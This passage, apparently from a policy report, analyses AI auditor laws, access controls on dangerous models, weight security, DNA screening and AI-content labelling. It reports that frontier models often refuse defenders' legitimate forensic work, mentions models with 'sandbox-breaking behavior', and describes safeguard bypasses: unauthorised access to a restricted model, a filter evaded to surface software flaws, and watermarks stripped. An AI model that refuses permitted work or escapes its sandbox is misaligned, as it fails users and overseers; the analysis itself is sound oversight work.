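California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for independent verification organizations. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria, after hearing from working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The agency expected the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year under an earlier version of the bill, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

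SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire a verifier, so California will have a way to recognise qualified auditors but no audit duty for frontier developers. Illinois has that duty but no system for licensing auditors. In principle, the two approaches would be simple to combine. SB 813 gives companies a mild incentive to volunteer for audits, because an audit that followed a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system.

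An earlier, more ambitious version of SB 813, described in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), would have set up a state AI Standards and Safety Commission. The legislature gave the work to an existing agency instead.

### Why the start dates are late

No US government has licensed an auditor of frontier developers, and there is no official count of organisations that could do the work. The FRONTIER Act would order the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report on the market for auditors a year after enactment. Outside government, only a few groups, including METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research, have a public record of examining frontier developers' unreleased models or internal conduct. METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI covered only one week of one incident. A yearly audit of a whole company would cover far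 more, and several companies would need one at about the same time.

Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise no auditor can judge that role's work. By that standard, an audit team would need people who understand training, security, model evaluation and biological weapons. Some would need security clearances to compare a company's defences with classified information about the threats it faces.

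Large accounting firms could do part of this auditing. They have thousands of staff who know how to sample records and test internal controls, and Illinois would let them contract with technical experts in frontier model safety. But if every firm hired the same few dozen specialists, the number of audits would grow faster than the supply of expertise.

Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act rely on generally accepted auditing standards or methods. In accounting, such standards cover planning, evidence and independence, and much of that applies to AI audits too. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation should manage AI, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that certify compliance with it. Neither defines adequate protection against a model that might help make a biological weapon. Krywko reports that there is still no standard for a rigorous audit of a frontier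 developer.

The EU's code of practice allows for the shortage of experts. It requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, but CSIS notes that developers can skip it if they cannot find adequate experts or if the model is similar to one already judged safe enough. Excusing developers who cannot find experts is sensible for now, but it gives them a reason not to look very hard.

If Congress had passed the July bill on 4 December 2026, the three sets of rules it requires within 180 days would have been due on 2 June 2027. These would set minimum requirements for frameworks, establish the licensing system for verifiers, and define when a model or framework has changed significantly. Few significant federal rules are finished that quickly. Even if the Under Secretary met the deadline and licensed a verifier the same day, the largest developers would have had until June 2028 to hire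 one. If no verifier with spare capacity ever got a licence, the duty to hire one would never begin.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a useful comparison. The US Congress passed it in July 2002, less than eight months after the energy company Enron went bankrupt amid an accounting scandal. Large listed companies did not need outside audits of their internal controls until financial years ending from November 2004, even though the accounting profession was over a century old.

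### Objections, and how far the replies go

Critics worry that an auditor will go easy on a client that can replace it. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. Both Illinois and the FRONTIER Act ban fees that depend on the audit's result, but both let the developer choose the auditor, and neither text clearly prevents an auditor from also selling the company consulting work. There is good evidence for having someone other than the client choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes an experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the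 factories they audited cut their pollution. An AI developer's safety framework is harder to recheck than a pollution reading, but a government could still assign the auditors and pool the fees.

Personal ties, as well as money, can weaken evaluators' independence. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside the company with access like that of its own risk teams and a right to publish. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", because the evaluators would come to see the staff as colleagues and friends. Regular rotation would help, as US law requires for the lead partner on a listed company's audit, but it would remove evaluators who had learned how the company works. Amodei also wants Anthropic to keep the right to redact sensitive material, but not to remove findings because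 they are unflattering. A regulator that sees the full report could check whether the company follows this rule.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, warns of "regulatory moats", rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) also notes that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act. The revenue and spending thresholds address most of this objection, since an audit fee would be tiny for a company that has spent $10 billion on AI. The rules may hurt smaller auditors more than smaller developers, because large audit firms can more easily afford licensing. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if a cheap model became as dangerous as an expensive one, Congress would have to amend the law to cover its developer.

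The same group points out that industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights. The Illinois audit has the same limit, so a company could pass it while its products discriminated against job applicants or spread fake recordings of a political candidate. The usual reply is that the scarce specialists should examine the worst dangers first, which is reasonable for a first law. But an audit requirement passed after an incident of mass deception would then need a different scope and different experts.

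Miranda Bogen, who founded the CDT's AI Governance Lab and once led responsible-AI work at Meta, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act would only partly force developers to fix what auditors find. A very large developer would face fines of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond to a report. But the bill itself contains no fine for rejecting the verifier's advice, and it leaves the Under Secretary to decide by rule when corrective action becomes compulsory. The verifier must alert the Commerce Secretary to an imminent catastrophic risk, but most bad findings would fall well short of that. A legislature could close the gap by requiring developers to fix each serious weakness by a set date or explain to the regulator why they have not.

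Verifiers would also face little legal pressure to be thorough. The bill makes them immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they assessed, except where a victim of death or serious injury can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might enter the market without immunity, since one disaster could bankrupt them, but immunity leaves the threat of losing a licence as the main incentive to be thorough.

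That threat depends on the official who would issue the licences, and the July bill barely establishes the office. It defines the Under Secretary for AI Security in one line, as someone the Commerce Secretary appoints. It authorises no budget for the office, whereas the June draft would have funded CAISI, and the office's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers. Congress could fix these gaps with a page of text, which would probably matter more than any change to the audit rules.

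### A duty to hire an auditor, and a duty to pass

A duty to hire an auditor is easy to define, and a legislature could quickly copy the Illinois text. A regulator can confirm that a signed report exists, that the auditor has no stake in the company and that the report covers the required topics. Checking the quality of audits is harder, because someone would need to repeat part of the work on a sample of them. A legislature could start with the audit firms available now if it kept the first audits narrow, for example by covering only the monitoring of internal agents and access to model weights. If the accord's signatories keep their promise, they will already have auditors under contract, and a law could bind the signatories within months.

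A duty to pass an audit would stop a company from releasing or using a model until the auditor was satisfied. This requires an agreed standard for what is adequate, and two auditors could not consistently apply the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and risks. It would also let a handful of private audit firms halt a company's business, which would put those firms under much more pressure. It would be better to start by requiring companies to pass audits of specific controls that an auditor can verify, such as keeping complete logs or restricting who can copy the weights. Legislators could probably do that within a year or two, while a general finding that a developer is safe enough is much further off.

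A narrow audit could have helped in the Hugging Face case. The lack of monitoring was an ongoing gap rather than a single mistake, so an auditor who sampled OpenAI's internal test runs in the spring might have found it. An auditor who checked only the company's public products would have found the safeguards working.

The hiring duty is easier to revise, because accepted best practice can change without a new statute. The FRONTIER Act adds a yearly review of the minimum requirements for frameworks. But if verifiers found that they could not apply the test that weighs benefits against risks, Congress would still have to pass a law to replace it.

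## Controls on who can use a model or hold its weights

Access controls limit who may use a model or one of its abilities, and who may hold its weights. A developer can verify its customers, reserve the most dangerous functions for people it has vetted, and guard the weights against theft. Suppliers outside the AI industry can also screen orders for things a misuser would need next, such as made-to-order DNA. Companies already do all of this voluntarily, so it should be quick to require. But a limit on customers works only until someone publishes the weights of a model with the same ability, which takes roughly four to seven months according to 2026 estimates.

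### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which blocks many requests in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access to it only to people and organisations it has vetted.

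Fable's hacking filter works in two stages. A probe, which reads the numbers the model computes internally while it answers, checks all traffic and flags anything related to hacking. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead. The filter triggered so consistently on Anthropic's hacking tests that the company considers Fable no more useful to an attacker than Opus 4.8. With the filter off, Fable wrote a working exploit, code that uses a software flaw to take control of a program, in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser.

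Anthropic tries to restrict Fable in ways that hinder attackers more than defenders. Fable will search source code for flaws, because defenders normally have the source code. It will not search compiled programs, which attackers more often have to work from.

The blog post *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* compares Anthropic's vetting to banks' know-your-customer checks. A bank ties each account to a real identity, learns what normal activity looks like and watches high-risk customers more closely. Anthropic asks applicants to its Cyber Verification Program for details of the organisation and the person applying, a description of their security work, and a statement that they have certain security controls in place. Individual applicants can get the Defense tier but not the Red Team tier. Participants must also let Anthropic store their data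 so that it can look for misuse. For Mythos models, the storage period is normally 30 days, though some customers with an earlier exemption can keep that exemption.

Any company that pays for Claude Enterprise can also use Mythos without that vetting, through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. These customers can use the model to find flaws but can't freely instruct it to attack something.

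OpenAI has built a similar system with more levels. Its Daybreak programme has a Blue tier for most defenders and a Red tier for people whose job includes writing exploits. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) lists the conditions, which include identity checks, monitoring, legal attestations and, for individuals, a physical security key. OpenAI also measured how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as bypassing a login, at each access level. Its public model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5 percent, or 2.0 percent with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in the Red tier, completed 95.0 percent. Blue access reduces interruptions in ordinary defensive work but allows few additional attack requests, so the vetting for Red matters most for preventing attacks.

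OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI gave paying customers a version with strong filters and gave a small group of "alpha testers" the full hacking ability. Fortune (2026) reported that the testers included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether it chose them well.

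### How people got past the controls

Anthropic first limited a model to selected organisations on 7 April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to some 40 technology firms and other institutions. A group on the chat service Discord gained unauthorised access the same day, before the US cybersecurity agency CISA had it, according to Tech Brew (2026). Bloomberg reported that one member was a contractor for Anthropic (Fortune, 2026). The group guessed where the model was running, using information that hackers had earlier obtained from Mercor, an AI training start-up. About two weeks later the group was still using the model, though apparently not for attacks.

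Anthropic had chosen its customers carefully, but the leak came through a supplier. A law that required developers to check only their customers would not have covered that supplier. The duty would need to include contractors and anyone else with access to the restricted version.

Filters can also fail. In June, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5, an earlier public model, identify software flaws that its filter should have kept it from discussing. The Commerce Department responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), all the other models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic has an interest in calling the lapse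 minor, but others could repeat that comparison.

Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts more ordinary coding. The company concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a safeguard). An inspector could confirm that a filter exists and sample what it blocks, but every developer would violate a law that required an unbreakable one.

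### Guarding the weights

Filters and account bans work only while the developer runs the model, so they do nothing against someone who has copied the weights. The Discord group had access to Mythos Preview but not its weights, so Anthropic could withdraw that access.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, offers the best-known scale for this kind of security. The scale grades developers by the strongest attacker they could probably stop. The right-hand column below adds the kind of evidence an outside inspector could ask for.

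| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | What an inspector could look at |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary security certificates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Certificates and the results of a hired break-in test |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Lists of who can copy the weights, approval records, logs of outgoing data |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking services | All of these, plus tests by government hackers |
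| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | The same, with much less confidence in the answer |

A company can keep few copies of the weights, require two people to approve any new copy, and cap how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. If the weights take up 2 terabytes and the cap is 10 megabits a second, a thief using the whole allowance would need more than 18 days to copy them, which gives the security team time to notice. A company's cap on its own servers doesn't protect a copy on a cloud provider's servers, so a law would have to bind every company that hosts the weights.

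In May 2025 Anthropic said it had adopted a security standard meant mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, but not the most sophisticated state hackers or some insiders. The protection it claims is roughly in the middle of RAND's scale of security levels. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to guide how tightly the company should secure models with particular abilities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but it sets no minimum level of security.

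An outsider can check most of the controls up to SL3 the way auditors already check banks. Above that level, a failed attempt to break in is as ambiguous as a low score on a capability test, because the company may be secure or the testers may have been less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence service. A law could require specific controls now, with confidential inspections, since publishing the details would help a thief. It could not sensibly require companies to be "secure against state attackers", because nobody could tell which ones complied.

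### How much time a restriction buys

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed models by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute estimated the lag on hacking tasks at four to seven months. Adding these lags to the date a company first restricted a model gives a rough date when anyone could download an equally capable model and use it without filters or an account that could be closed.

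| Restricted model | First restricted release | Open match after 4 months | Open match after 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 7 November 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra (full hacking ability) | 3 September 2026 | 3 January 2027 | 3 April 2027 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 9 March 2027 | 9 June 2027 |

An access rule passed after an accident would take effect too late to do much about the ability that caused it. Suppose a model causes an accident three months after its release, the legislature passes an access rule the next day, and the rule takes effect three months later, as SB 53 did. The model would then have been out for six months. Epoch estimates that open models catch up in four months, and the longest UK estimate is seven, so the rule would give defenders at most one more month. A rule already in force when each new model is released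 would give them four to seven months each time.

Some defenders use a head start well. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has worked with successive Claude models all year. Its engineer Brian Grinstead told Anthropic that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find (quoted in Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), but Mythos 5.2 still found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. Mozilla can repair and ship a browser quickly, while a hospital running old software might not finish its repairs within seven months, and some of its suppliers may no longer exist.

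The lag could be longer than these estimates suggest. Open developers may tune their models to public tests, which would make their scores overstate how well the models do on real targets. Restricting a leading model may also slow its imitators, because some of them train on its outputs (distillation). Anthropic says others do this illicitly with Claude, and a model with few users leaves them fewer outputs to copy. If the main open developers stopped publishing their weights, these estimates would no longer mean much.

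The lag could also be shorter. The UK institute's hacking tests showed that an attacker can partly make up for a weaker model with a larger budget, and anyone who stole the weights would face no lag. Both estimates describe mid-2026, and neither covers help with biological weapons, where a restriction might delay misuse for more or less time than it does for hacking.

### Screening DNA orders

Someone who gets dangerous advice from a model still has to turn it into something physical. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known biological or chemical weapon. To make some pathogens, that person would need DNA, and the simplest way to get it is to order it from a company that makes it to specification.

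A careful supplier of synthetic DNA compares each order with the genes of controlled pathogens and toxins. If something matches, staff check who the customer is and whether their work plausibly requires it, and they can refuse the order or call the police. Members of an industry consortium have done this voluntarily since 2009. The check doesn't depend on which model the customer used, so it keeps working after open-weight models catch up with restricted ones.

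Screening of synthetic DNA orders has gaps. Researchers at MIT reported in 2024 that 36 of 38 suppliers had shipped them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. In October 2025, a team led by Microsoft showed that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned toxins most likely to work. A mandate would help with the first gap by binding suppliers that screen badly or not at all, and it could address the second by requiring regular software updates.

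Screening has had wide support in the United States for years, including from the companies that would have to do it, but it still isn't law. A bill introduced in 2026 waited more than seven months in committee without reaching the stage where members amend and vote on it. In 2024 the White House took a weaker route, requiring federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace those rules within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement.

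The bill stalled because Congress has little time and no attacker has yet used ordered DNA, not because opponents defeated it. This fits Kingdon's account of finished solutions waiting for a problem well. A DNA screening requirement would probably be the quickest useful law to pass after a biological attack, but after a cyberattack the bill's sponsors might again struggle to get a vote.

### Who loses access

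Filters and vetting also block people who are trying to protect others. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that frontier models often refuse defenders' requests. While investigating the July breach, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model because American ones kept refusing to help with the forensic work. OpenAI admits its safety checks on Astra will sometimes block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

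Developers reply that they can refine the filters and vet more people. Anthropic recorded about 55 percent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 in November than with Fable 5.1, and it says the safeguards are as strong as before. But its rules serve large security teams better than volunteers. Individual applicants can't get the Red Team tier, even if they maintain a free software library that thousands of companies rely on. A law could require developers to decide on applications within a few days, explain refusals and offer a faster route to anyone responding to an attack.

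Foreign defenders have also had less access. Anthropic extended Mythos Preview's programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, but Mythos 5.1 went first to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). A flaw in widely used software endangers a hospital in Kenya as much as one in Ohio. Supporters of tight limits argue that every new user is another possible leak, which is a reason to vet users by identity, purpose and security. A developer can check these in advance. Nationality is a poor substitute and, as Anthropic found in June, harder to verify at short notice.

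The companies that vet customers also profit from selling to them. OpenAI regards sales to cyber defenders as a critical revenue stream, according to Fortune, and it decides which security firms get its best tools. A developer could refuse access to a firm whose products compete with its own. Publishing the criteria and letting rejected firms appeal to a regulator would limit this, and an auditor could compare accepted and rejected applications.

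Developers who publish a model's weights can't vet its later users, because anyone who downloads the weights can pass them on. Requiring these developers to vet users would amount to banning publication of the most capable open models. If the law exempted them, vetting would stop restricting access to a capability once an open model had it. A legislature could limit the ban to models that score high on tests for a few named dangers, but the ban would still not bind developers in other countries, and several of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

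### How ready the three controls are

Specialists surveyed by Uuk and colleagues in 2024 doubted customer screening more than any other measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since built it. The simplest legal trigger for requiring it would be a developer's decision to offer a version with weaker safeguards than the public one, because no one would have to agree on a score first. But a developer could avoid the requirement by giving everyone the unfiltered model, so the law would also have to require filters for a few named dangers, such as writing exploits for unpatched software.

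| Readiness question | Vetting users of dangerous functions | Securing weights | Screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the duty be defined? | Yes, with the trigger and minimum filters above | Yes for named controls; no for "secure against states" | Yes; suppliers already have lists to compare orders with |
| Can compliance be checked? | Yes; an inspector can sample customer files and send false applications | Controls can; resistance to the strongest attackers can't | Yes, with disguised test orders |
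| Are there people to check it? | Banks and identity-checking firms employ many with the basic skills | Plenty for ordinary controls; few can imitate a state attacker | A small number of specialists, with far fewer companies to inspect than in banking |
| Would it have mattered in the incident? | No at Hugging Face, where no customer was involved; yes if a criminal used a public model | Only if the harm began with stolen weights | Only in an attack that used ordered DNA |
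| How soon could it bind? | Within months for the largest developers | Months for basic controls, years for the top levels | Months for established suppliers, longer for small ones |
| Can it be revised? | Yes, if an agency can change the list of functions | Yes, if an agency can update the controls | Yes, if an agency can update the list of sequences |

Any vetting law should also deal with applicants who try another company after one rejects them. Someone whom OpenAI rejects for giving a false identity can apply to Anthropic, and a DNA customer rejected for the same reason can go to another supplier. A shared register of confirmed fraud would prevent most of this. It would need a way for people to correct mistakes, because a wrong entry could shut an honest researcher out of every major model.

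## Labels and watermarks on AI-generated content

Unlike access controls, labelling rules let almost anyone use a model, but require the companies involved to mark its output so that people can tell generated pictures or recordings from real ones. Content provenance is information attached to or hidden in a file that shows where the file came from and whether AI made it. China, the European Union and California all have provenance laws in force. These laws could help against some kinds of deception, but the marks are easy to lose, and platforms often ignore those that remain.

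### How the marks work, and how they fail

The simplest way to label AI-generated content is to write a record into the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, maintains the leading standard. An image generator that follows it attaches a record of which tool made the image and when, then signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can use a matching public key to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered it or the image since.

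The signature makes the record hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from deleting it. A screenshot is a new file with no record, and software that re-encodes a video often drops the record too. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos*, a clip from OpenAI's video generator Sora kept its record when a reporter saved it with the site's download button, but not when it was saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as".

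A watermark is part of the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. Google's SynthID slightly changes pixels or sound in a pattern that software can detect but people don't notice. In text, the pattern has to go into the choice of words, which is possible because a language model often has several good candidates for the next word. In a simplified version of the method, a secret key marks half the candidates as favoured at each step, and the model picks those more often. An unmarked text of 200 words would contain about 100 favoured words, give or take 7. A watermarked one might contain 140, which would almost never happen by chance. If someone rewrites half the words, the expected count drops to 120, which is much weaker evidence. A complete paraphrase by another model removes the watermark, bringing the count back to about 100.

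Detectors look for statistical traces of AI generation in content that nobody marked. They need no help from the company that made the model, but they sometimes flag human work as AI-generated and miss content that is. In June 2026 Epoch AI tested three commercial text detectors on 495 passages that well-known writers had published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4 percent, including 10 percent of the fiction. All three caught almost all the AI text written from a simple prompt. They missed 10 to 18 percent of the passages in which a model imitated a particular author's style, including about a quarter or more of the scientific writing.

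Even if a detector wrongly flags only 4 percent of human-written posts, most of its flags can be wrong when nearly all the posts are human-written. Suppose a website receives 100,000 posts a day, of which 2,000 come from AI models imitating human writers. A detector with Originality.ai's error rates would correctly flag about 1,640 of them. It would also flag 4 percent of the 98,000 human posts, or 3,920, so about 70 percent of its flags would be wrong. If half the posts were AI-written, about 5 percent of its flags would be wrong.

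Pangram made no errors on 495 passages, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. At that rate, it could wrongly flag nearly 600 human posts a day on the same website while catching about 1,800 AI ones.

### The three laws

| | China | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September 2026 |
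| What AI companies must do | Put a visible label and a hidden record on text, images, audio and video | Put a machine-readable mark on text, images, audio and video | Put a hidden mark on images, audio and video, and offer a free tool that reads it |
| What others must do | Platforms must check uploads and label AI content | Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it | From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show provenance data; from 2028, new cameras must record it |
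| Penalty | Set by other laws | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation per day |

China's rules go furthest in dividing responsibility for labelling among AI companies, platforms and users. Under the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a platform must label a post as AI-generated if the file's metadata shows it, as possibly generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected if the platform detects other traces. Detectors make mistakes, so some people's own work will be labelled as suspected. The rules ban maliciously removing labels or supplying tools for doing so. But an AI company may give a user content without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the company keeps a log for at least six months. Caixin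 Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, the video app Douyin and other large firms introduced labels or detection tools when the rules took effect. These announcements don't show how many AI posts actually carry a label.

In the EU, the duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act. The AI Omnibus, a July 2026 law amending the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months but left Article 50 almost unchanged. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the only concession was to give generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. In June, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* says the code generally asks companies to combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark because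 no single technique is good enough.

California has amended its 2024 law twice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) postponed the law's start from January to August 2026 and added the duties for platforms and cameras, including a ban on platforms knowingly stripping provenance data where they can technically avoid it. SB 1000 then extended the law from AI companies with more than a million monthly users to those of every size. It also removed the duty to offer users a visible label but kept the requirement for a hidden one, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The law doesn't cover text.

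### What happened when people checked

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had posted 516 AI-made images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

Indicator repeated the audit with more than 200 items in March 2026. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Labels were missing partly because companies put the information in different places. *AI disclosure on social media*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, explains that Meta's generator used a metadata field that Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and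 YouTube did not. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything in the audit that came from OpenAI's tools, which suggests that companies could fix much of the problem by agreeing on which metadata fields to write and read.

Other checks also found that platforms often failed to label AI content. In 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video to eight platforms, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database. None kept the C2PA record, and only YouTube gave any notice, in a description that viewers had to click to see. AI Forensics, which examined real search results instead of uploading its own content, found labels on about half of TikTok's AI imagery. On Instagram it found only 13 AI posts, and 23 percent of them had labels.

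These audits used or found content that platforms had a fair chance of recognising, but a forger can choose a tool that adds no mark. If half the fakes in an election came from such tools, a platform that labelled 67 percent of the other half would label only about a third of all the fakes.

All the platform audits also took place before the European and Californian laws applied, so they measure how well platforms kept voluntary promises. Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS did the first check after the laws took effect, looking at the detection tools that AI companies now have to provide. They covered 13 companies that they judged large enough for California's law to apply, and published the results on 12 August 2026. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* found no public tool at seven of the companies, and only one of the other six had a tool that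 recognised every image from its own generator. The laws had been in effect for only ten days, though the companies had known about the duty since 2024. At $5,000 a day, a company in breach since 2 August would have owed about $55,000 by then, assuming one violation a day.

There is less evidence on how well watermarks resist removal. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, showed Google's Gemini five Google-made images whose watermarks had been removed, and Gemini recognised all five, perhaps because an invisible mark remained. Five images are too few to show much about what a determined forger could do. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's law, concedes in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) that some marking methods can't yet withstand file compression, added noise or spoofing, in which someone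 forges a mark.

### Which incidents labels could affect

Labels are most useful when a file circulates for a while before people act on it. A court, an insurer or a newsroom that receives a suspicious photograph has time to look for a mark, and finding one would be strong evidence that the photograph was AI-generated. Labels help less with election fakes, because most voters won't check for a mark themselves. In Slovakia in 2023, recordings in which a candidate seemed to boast of rigging the vote went viral days before the election, and he lost. A platform could have labelled the recordings if the tool that made them had marked the sound and the mark had survived, but nobody knows how many votes that would have changed.

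Labels are much weaker against live deception. The Assembly committee describes a Hong Kong company that lost $25.6 million after an employee joined a video call in which every other participant was a deepfake. An employee following instructions from what looks like the chief financial officer won't stop to run a verification tool, and the criminals could have used software that adds no mark. Requiring staff to confirm large transfers by calling a known number would have been more useful.

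Content labels would have made no difference to the Hugging Face breach, where no one was fooled by a fake picture or recording. They would not help against a biological attack either.

### The danger of passing a label law because it is there

Labelling laws are unusually easy to pass. SB 1000 cleared the California Senate by 33 votes to 1, and the Assembly committee recorded no opposition in June. TechNet, a technology trade group, was willing to support the bill if it was amended. Voters are also more familiar with AI images, which they see every day, than with sandboxes or model weights. After any kind of disaster, a legislator who wants to show quick action on AI could copy one of three existing laws, and few companies would oppose it.

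A labelling law could do harm if the legislature then failed to respond to the incident itself. Kingdon's windows of opportunity are short, and a government that has just passed an "AI safety law" may find it easy to move on. This is still a prediction. The leading bills in Congress after the Hugging Face breach concentrated on testing, audits and incident reports. Governor Newsom signed SB 1000 into law 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the Assembly committee had heard it on 16 June, before the breach. Legislators could avoid this mistake by asking whether anyone in the incident was harmed by believing that AI-made content was real. If not, a labelling law may still be worth passing, but it shouldn't replace a response to the incident.

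### Can a partial label do more harm than good?

Becker's press release, EIN Presswire's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), accepts that transparency alone can't prevent election misinformation or fraud, but argues that provenance data gives voters and journalists another way to check what they see. Much AI content also comes from people who make no effort to hide its origin, and labels can identify it with little effort. Labels also seem to affect what people believe. Fast Company Middle East describes a 2024 study in which labels on manipulated media reduced belief in the claims, though words such as "false" worked better than labels that only described how the image was made.

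The main argument against partial labelling is that people may take a missing label as a sign that something is real. Becker himself made this argument when he proposed dropping the visible label from California's law. In 2020, the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues similarly found that readers rated false headlines without a warning as more accurate when other false headlines carried one. AI labels may not have the same effect, since labelling a picture as AI-made does not mean judging it false. But the worry is serious because the most careful forgers will avoid tools that add marks, so their fakes will be unlabelled.

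People can also use marks to discredit real pictures. Someone could run a genuine photograph of a crime through an AI editor, change almost nothing, and point to the resulting mark as proof that the photograph is fake. SB 1000 reduces this risk by excluding minor changes such as cropping, resizing and colour correction.

Hidden marks with a public tool to read them seem better than visible labels for now. Journalists can check for them, and casual viewers, who don't see them, aren't led to assume that unmarked pictures are real. That risk returns when platforms display the data, as California will require from January 2027. Platforms could reduce it by labeling unmarked pictures "origin unknown". Cameras that sign their photographs would also help, because real pictures could then carry evidence of their origin.

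### How ready labelling is

Legislators can define a labeling requirement for images, audio and video, because California's law already lists what a mark must contain, such as the company, the AI system and the time the content was created. Text is less ready for such a requirement because, although a company can watermark it, paraphrasing removes the watermark. Regulators should not punish anyone based only on a text detector's result.

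Compliance with labeling and watermarking rules is easier to check than compliance with most AI safety measures. One journalist audited five platforms by uploading about 200 files, and a consumer protection office could do the same every month without hiring experts on frontier models. Inspectors will find it much harder to deal with fakes made with open-weight models. California will prohibit websites from knowingly offering generators that add no marks, but someone who has downloaded a generator can often remove the marking step.

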